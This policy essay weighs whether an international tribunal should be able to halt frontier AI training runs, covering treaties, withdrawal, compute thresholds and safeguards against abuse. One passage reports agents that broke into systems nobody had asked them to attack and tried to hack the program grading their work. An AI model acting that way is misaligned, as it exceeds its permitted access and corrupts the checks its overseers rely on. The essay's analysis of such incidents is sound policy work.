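The International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change is an encouraging precedent. A group of countries led by Vanuatu persuaded the General Assembly to request it in March 2023, and the judges answered unanimously 28 months later. They said that states must exercise due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, which includes regulating private companies. An opinion on AI might similarly explain what a state must do to supervise a company that is training a dangerous model. National judges could cite the opinion, and negotiators could use it as a starting point for a treaty.

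Governments sometimes act on these opinions, though slowly. In 2019 the court advised that the UK should end its administration of the Chagos Islands as quickly as possible. The UK rejected the opinion at first, but in 2025 it signed a treaty to hand the islands to Mauritius.

The judges were much less decisive on a subject closer to the security of the major powers. The General Assembly had asked whether using nuclear weapons could ever be lawful, and in 1996 the judges answered that they could not reach a definite conclusion for a state whose survival was at stake. They split seven to seven on this part, and the president's casting vote decided it. They could divide in the same way over whether a state may build superintelligence for its own defence. An advisory opinion also could not settle whether a particular run in C had exceeded a limit, at least not before the run was over.

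### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests building compliance into AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks on their own. A treaty-following agent would generally obey its user but refuse any action that violated a designated treaty. If a state ran its ministries and armed forces with such agents, its officials could not use them to break the treaty. Other states might then need fewer intrusive inspections, which are a large part of what governments dislike about AI treaties.

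The proposal probably suits rules on using AI better than limits on developing it. An agent could refuse to attack another country's power grid. It could also refuse to help with a forbidden training run, but engineers could start the run with ordinary software instead. *Treaty-Following AI* deals with agents that states deploy and leaves aside those of private companies, so the proposal would not cover the company in the test case without further rules.

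State A would also have to trust that B's agents were following the treaty and that B had no others, which could require separate inspections. The agents would have to interpret the treaty too. If one of B's agents decided that merging two smaller models did not count as a single run, A could disagree, and the two states would again need someone to settle the question. *Treaty-Following AI* therefore considers special rules of interpretation and arbitral or adjudicatory bodies for these treaties. It also argues that the law should treat an agent's acts as those of the state that deployed it, so that B could not blame the software. The proposal could reduce the number of breaches that reached a tribunal, but states would still need one.

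### Leaving the agreement and lifting the limits

States may be more willing to accept binding rulings if they know how their obligations can end. Finke uses "exit" for both a single state's withdrawal and the lifting of limits for everyone, which could happen in stages as certain conditions were met or by ending the agreement completely. These cases differ for a tribunal. When the parties raise the limit together, a training run that used to be a breach becomes lawful. When one state withdraws alone, its companies are free to continue while the other states are still bound.

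Finke assumes that NATO members and China have agreed to a compute threshold. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the threshold. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The parties would then decide whether to accept them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

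A five-year agreement is short compared with the 20-year ban in *A Narrow Path*. The shorter term might make signing easier, but it also favors any state that wants to resume training, which could refuse every proposed condition and extension until the agreement expired. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of signatories could be enough to move to the next phase. This would make deadlock less likely, but states outside the group would have less reason to sign.

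Finke recommends that a state wishing to withdraw give four months' notice and show that extraordinary events have occurred. The main worry is that a country outside the agreement could suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory with this notice period could leave in time to stay ahead. In a sample of 86 international agreements that Finke cites, only about 28% had a shorter notice period.

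Finland left the land-mine treaty in January 2026, after six months' notice, because it felt threatened by Russia, which had never joined. Other countries on Russia's border left for the same reason. A state that had stopped training large models under an international agreement might also leave if it felt threatened by a rival that hadn't joined.

A four-month notice period is enough to stop B from escaping the test case by withdrawing, since the run has only six weeks left when A complains. It would be less effective against a planned withdrawal, because B could give notice, spend the four months preparing and lawfully start the run on the day its withdrawal took effect. A year's notice would give the other states more time to respond, but it would leave an honest signatory exposed for longer if an outsider really was catching up.

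The parties might also disagree about whether a withdrawal was valid. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and some states still regard it as bound. Finke does not say how signatories should handle such a dispute. A tribunal could decide whether the extraordinary events cited for a withdrawal had occurred, but only if the treaty gave it that power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets each state decide this for itself, as did the ABM Treaty, which the United States left in 2002 after giving six months' notice.

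## The arguments for and against a power to stop research

Even if every state obeyed an AI tribunal, it might be a mistake to create one. The argument for giving an international body the power to stop AI research rests on four claims:

1. Some AI development could cause a catastrophe that crosses borders.
2. National laws and company promises cannot contain that risk.
3. Limits on development need someone who can find that a project has broken them.
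4. Neither the developers nor their rivals should make that finding.

Few people defend all four claims. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues for the first and much of the second, but opposes a general pause. Miotti defends the first two and sees no need for a global regulator.

### Whether the danger is serious enough

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for alarm. The first is that AI systems now help build their successors, so progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He concedes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults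 could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Similar experiments led to attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) stress that all this happened during research and testing, before the companies released the models. A law that covered only released products would have missed it, which is a good reason to regulate development as well.

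Some people at AI companies fear much worse. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that p(doom) estimates look more precise and empirical than they are. It asks for an explanation of how each catastrophe would happen, and expects most new risks to resemble old ones that societies already know how to manage. It sees little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition, but accepts that such software can do terrible damage in the wrong hands.

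The objection weakens Hubinger's number, which no record of past disasters supports. The 2026 incidents are good evidence that agents can do harm their developers never ordered, but they are weak evidence about extinction, and Amodei's forecast is one executive's opinion. However, a tribunal would not have to decide whether the agents had a will of their own, since a botnet does the same damage whether they did or not. Refusing to give a number doesn't avoid making an estimate either, because a government that lets a run go ahead is treating the risk as low enough to accept.

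### Whether national rules would be enough

Companies say they would slow down if others did. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it. Hunt sees no sign that the companies will coordinate a slowdown themselves, because each feels compelled to keep up with the rest.

Anthropic's own conduct supports him. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that the company now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help to develop later ones, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A company that waited three months on its own could lose its lead. Amodei may well be sincere, but Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI is less charitable. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Bullock says that Anthropic has supported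 exactly one federal bill, an industry draft that would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

National law could work much better than promises. Amodei wants the American government to be able to block the training of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, and most of the leading companies are under its jurisdiction. But Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, argues that a company can usually get around a local ban by moving. In the test case, the company in State B has already put its chips in State C. Amodei also estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If so, an American ban alone would delay the world's most capable model by about a year at most.

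Liability is another alternative to a tribunal, and it would not require anyone to agree on a limit in advance. Keep The Future Human, the website of Aguirre's essay, proposes strict, joint and several liability for AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous. A victim would not have to prove that anyone had been careless, and could recover full damages from any one of the companies responsible. Developers know their models better than any judge, and the prospect of financial ruin would give them a reason to use that knowledge.

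However, liability cannot make a company pay more than it is worth, so damage beyond that sum adds nothing to the deterrent. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to sue. Victims might also have to sue in another state's courts. Amodei wants both regulation and liability because he thinks neither is enough alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that liability does not give companies the right incentives.

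National regulators could handle most cases, and an international body would be needed mainly when a government fails to act or cannot reach the company. This is a reason to adopt a rule like the International Criminal Court's complementarity principle, but with a much shorter deadline for governments to act.

### What the limit should measure

A ruling on whether a project has broken a limit is only as useful as the limit itself. Training compute is an imprecise measure of danger, so *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a procedure for updating it.

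Regular updates to the limit may come too late, because progress sometimes jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. After another such invention, a training run just below 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that used to need 7.2 × 10²⁴. If the parties reviewed the limit every January, they might not respond to an invention in February for 11 months. Legal definitions can also become outdated. Lawfare criticised American bills for treating AI as a static technology, with definitions that might not fit the next models.

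Anthropic has proposed rules that would start with a compute threshold and later switch to a capability threshold. They would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. Exempting small firms is sensible in a national law, but a treaty with the same financial thresholds would also exempt a newcomer that had little revenue and spent $900 million a year on AI research, however dangerous its model.

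In his more recent proposals, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute. An expert agency would set the thresholds, and the government could block models that crossed them without a matching improvement in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he does not propose specific values for the thresholds.

People fear what an AI might be capable of, but a half-trained model does not have those capabilities yet. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how AI may develop, think that case-by-case regulation will fail because nobody knows how to reliably predict how dangerous a model will become. The low compute limit in the MIRI draft avoids this problem and makes the tribunal's job easy, but it would also stop many harmless projects.

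### What a delay would cost

Amodei makes the case against delay better than most of his critics. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a very large number of people could die because of a year's delay. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* gives the hypothetical example of a man with advanced cancer who is told he cannot have a treatment because it violates a pace set by an international committee.

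How much an order would delay medicine depends heavily on what it stops. Halting one company's training run in State C would hardly delay it, since doctors and researchers could use other models. A worldwide limit would delay it more, but companies could still use the idle chips to run existing models for customers or to do safety research, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests. The Dossier counters that nobody can slow down only the frightening parts of AI. This is partly right, because a model that gets better at biology may help with both vaccines and weapons.

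Another objection is that delay helps a rival. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes this as a criticism of one country stopping alone, and uses game theory to argue that a moratorium is in a state's own interest under certain conditions. If China complied too, it would not gain this advantage, but the moratorium would still delay innovation and empower bureaucracies.

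A delay is justified only if someone uses the time well. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

A pause can also increase the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that stops for some months and learns nothing about safety while stopped. If its computing power stays the same, the pause only prolongs exposure to the current level of risk. If its computing power keeps growing, the laboratory passes later danger points faster when it resumes, which reduces exposure there. In the worked example, the two effects cancel out for a pause that begins 12.8 months in, while an earlier pause lowers the risk and a later one raises it. Real researchers would presumably learn something about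 safety during a pause, which would make pausing safer than in the model. But if risk rises more than proportionally with speed, rushing to catch up afterwards could make it more dangerous.

### How sure the tribunal should be

A tribunal can make two mistakes. It can allow a project that turns out to be catastrophic, or stop one that would have been harmless. Let

- *p* be the probability that the project is catastrophic,
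- *L* be the loss from wrongly allowing it,
- *D* be the loss from wrongly stopping it.

Allowing the project has an expected loss of *pL*. Stopping it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*D*, because the order does damage only if the project was harmless. Stopping is better when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*D*, which is the same as *p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*).

If a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as a needless halt, the tribunal should stop any project with more than a 1% chance of causing one.

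| *L* compared with *D* | Stop if *p* exceeds | A familiar standard at about this level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One tenth | 91% | Criminal conviction, if it is better to free ten guilty people than to punish one innocent |
| Equal | 50% | "More likely than not" in a civil case |
| 9 times | 10% | |
| 99 times | 1% | |
| 9,999 times | 0.01% | The nuclear regulators' yearly limit for core damage |

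In the test case, stopping the run for its last six weeks would leave 10,000 chips idle, which would cost about $20 million at the rental price assumed earlier. If the danger is a botnet that would do $200 billion of damage, the tribunal should stop the run when the chance of this is above one in 10,000.

The answer is very different if one counts lives instead. Suppose a worldwide halt for a year would delay treatments that save a million people a year. If the halt would prevent a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people, it is justified when the risk is above one in 8,000. If the catastrophe would kill two million, the risk has to exceed 50%. Someone who also counts the people who would never be born after an extinction will accept a halt to prevent almost any risk of extinction.

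If the threshold is low, most of the projects that the tribunal stops would have been harmless. Of 100 projects that each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, about 99 would not cause one. The formula can justify stopping all 100, even though about 99 of the companies could truthfully say that they would have done no harm. Courts would normally call a 1% chance a suspicion, and few people would accept a permanent order based on one.

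The formula also assumes that a stop order removes all of the danger. If it removes only a share *s*, because another company soon trains a similar model, the threshold becomes *D* / (*D* + *sL*). With *L* still 99 times *D* and *s* at one tenth, this raises it from 1% to about 9%. An order that increases the danger, like the late pause in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, would be wrong at any value of *p*.

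Developers can also change *p*. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully the developer works, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. A tribunal could therefore let a training run resume once the company had fixed a specific fault, such as weak security around the model. Such an order would be harder to write for a danger that nobody yet knows how to fix.

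### Why judges should not choose the numbers

Experts could, at least in principle, narrow the dispute about *p*, but they cannot settle the disputes about *L* and *D*, which are partly about values. People disagree about how to compare growth with lives, how much weight future generations deserve, and whether a poor country that needs cheaper medicine should have to accept a precautionary delay that a rich country can more easily tolerate.

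*The Wicked Nature of AGI* (Doker, 2025) treats AGI as a "wicked problem", a term from the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber. On this view, a solution can be better or worse but never simply correct, and a mistake may be impossible to undo. The paper concludes that rules for AGI should stay flexible and change as people learn more.

Judges are trained to decide whether a party broke a rule, and they need not answer to voters. If a treaty required them to stop projects with an "unacceptable" risk, they would have to choose a ratio of *L* to *D* themselves, probably without admitting it. It would be better for the states to choose the ratio when they set the limit, and to revise it at regular meetings. The judges would decide only whether a project had exceeded the limit. This would keep the flexibility Doker wants but leave it with people whom voters can remove, at least in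 democracies.

### Slowing down or stopping altogether

Several critics of Amodei think his plan does far too little. Miotti argues that slowing the path to superintelligence would do nothing about the threat of extinction, which only a worldwide ban would address. Senator Sanders compared AI development to racing towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough. The bill that he and Representative Casar introduced would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place. Developers who violated the ban could go to prison for 20 years.

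Others object to the details. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, said that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would still let progress accelerate dramatically. Westover and Sheffield fear that government approval would end up letting companies continue dangerous work.

In terms of the formula, supporters of a ban believe *p* is high and *L* is close to unlimited, so no plausible benefit could justify a single attempt. A tribunal that weighed each project separately would then be harmful, because it might approve one. If the supporters are right about the risk, their conclusion follows. But a permanent ban would also give up the benefits permanently, and Amodei thinks people can learn to build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he does not specify what would lead the company to that conclusion.

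A temporary ban falls between these positions. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but might not be long enough. The AI Futures Project has warned that if companies stockpiled unused chips under an international agreement, AI could advance very fast once the agreement ended. A temporary ban should therefore also limit the stock of chips, or end in small steps.

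A ban would be simpler for a tribunal than pacing in one respect, since the judges would never have to decide whether a dangerous project was safe enough. They would still have to define superintelligence. Aguirre wants anything prohibited to be defined as precisely as possible, and would leave the many grey areas to institutions that manage permitted systems.

### Who could be trusted with the power

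Developers are poor judges of their own compliance. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the companies follow the practices they claim (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to this, but Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their secrets. He also expects that a company could satisfy a legal duty to report risks without revealing much.

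Governments may not use a power to stop research transparently or accountably. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next one. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. It cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this kind of action less transparent and accountable than a statute. The United States therefore already has the power to stop AI companies, with very few safeguards.

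A rival state would be even less trustworthy. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's first essay as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". An American regulator's finding against a Chinese laboratory would meet the same reaction, whatever the evidence.

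This is a good argument for an independent body, but that body could also abuse its power. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes pages about making AI behave but nothing about the officials who would control its kill switch. Le Pogam was criticising a national regulator. A bad decision by a world body would be harder to escape, because the research could not move to another country.

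Abuse would probably look like ordinary favouritism. If the tribunal stopped one laboratory's runs and ignored another's, the favoured laboratory would soon have the only advanced model, without the officials building anything. A body that also owned the most powerful AI in the world would be more dangerous than a tribunal that could only stop research. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint project with a monopoly on AGI. To stop one country seizing it, the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. Yet the United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide most other matters alone.

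An order to switch off a data centre affects a company and its customers, whereas an order to stop studying more efficient training methods would restrict what individual scientists may work on and publish. The MIRI draft would restrict both data centres and research. Governments have often used secrecy and security laws to silence critics, and a ban on research would give them another excuse to do so. The tribunal's orders should therefore cover training runs and chips first, and research only where the treaty names the method.

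### Whether the leading companies would benefit

Limits may protect the companies that ask for them. David Strom argues in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) that Amodei wants regulation that would slow his competitors and be run by auditors with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Le Pogam adds that rules written for companies with large legal teams let those companies shape the rules and keep newcomers out.

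A fixed compute limit could have this effect even if nobody intended it. Under the MIRI draft, the leading companies could keep selling their existing large models for years, while no newcomer could train one of the same size.

However, companies that want limits do give something up. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and a tight limit would prevent it from building better models. Investors were not worried by the postponement, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's second essay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not expect his proposals to do the company serious harm.

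A rule can be good even if some companies benefit from it. Airlines with strong safety records benefit from strict safety rules, but few passengers would want the rules abolished for that reason. The better response is to keep AI companies out of the tribunal's decisions. Nobody who owns shares in an AI company, or was recently paid by one, should serve on the tribunal or as an inspector. This would exclude many of the people who understand the technology best, so the treaty would have to pay to train others.

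### Safeguards that would narrow the power

Fixed rules are the most useful protection against abuse. The AI Futures Project thinks that rules based on risk assessment would be ideal if officials applied them well, but that their subjectivity makes them less robust to a malicious or incompetent government. A ban on any unapproved training run above a set number of FLOP leaves much less room for favouritism, but it will also stop some harmless runs and miss some dangerous ones. Those errors are probably worth accepting for a body that nobody can vote out, provided that the states can change the limit quickly.

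Orders to stop research should expire. The ten-day pause suggested earlier for suspected hidden sites would cost about $4.8 million for 10,000 chips, less than a quarter of the cost of stopping the run for six weeks, so weaker evidence can justify it. The tribunal should require much better evidence to extend the pause. Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified agency could extend the waiting period beyond the first 60 to 90 days. If the standard of proof didn't rise with each extension, repeated extensions could become a permanent ban that no state had voted for.

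A company should be able to appeal an order to judges who did not make it, and the order should stay in force during the appeal. Anthropic wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* also warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power."

The tribunal should publish its reasons within a fixed time and remove only the details that would help someone build a forbidden model or expose a source. The American restrictions of June 2026 ended in private talks, so outsiders had no ruling to compare with the next case. If rulings were published, a company that believed the tribunal had treated a rival more leniently could at least point to the difference.

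Compensation for wrongful orders would make a low standard of proof fairer. If 99 of every 100 halted projects are harmless, the states that benefit from the caution should pay for it. Companies that expect compensation also have less reason to hide their work. The treaty would have to define "wrongful". A developer whose training run exceeds the limit has broken the rule and should get no compensation, even if the model would have been harmless. A company halted because inspectors miscounted its chips should be compensated in full. No fund could compensate patients whose treatment was delayed by a halt, because nobody would know who they were.
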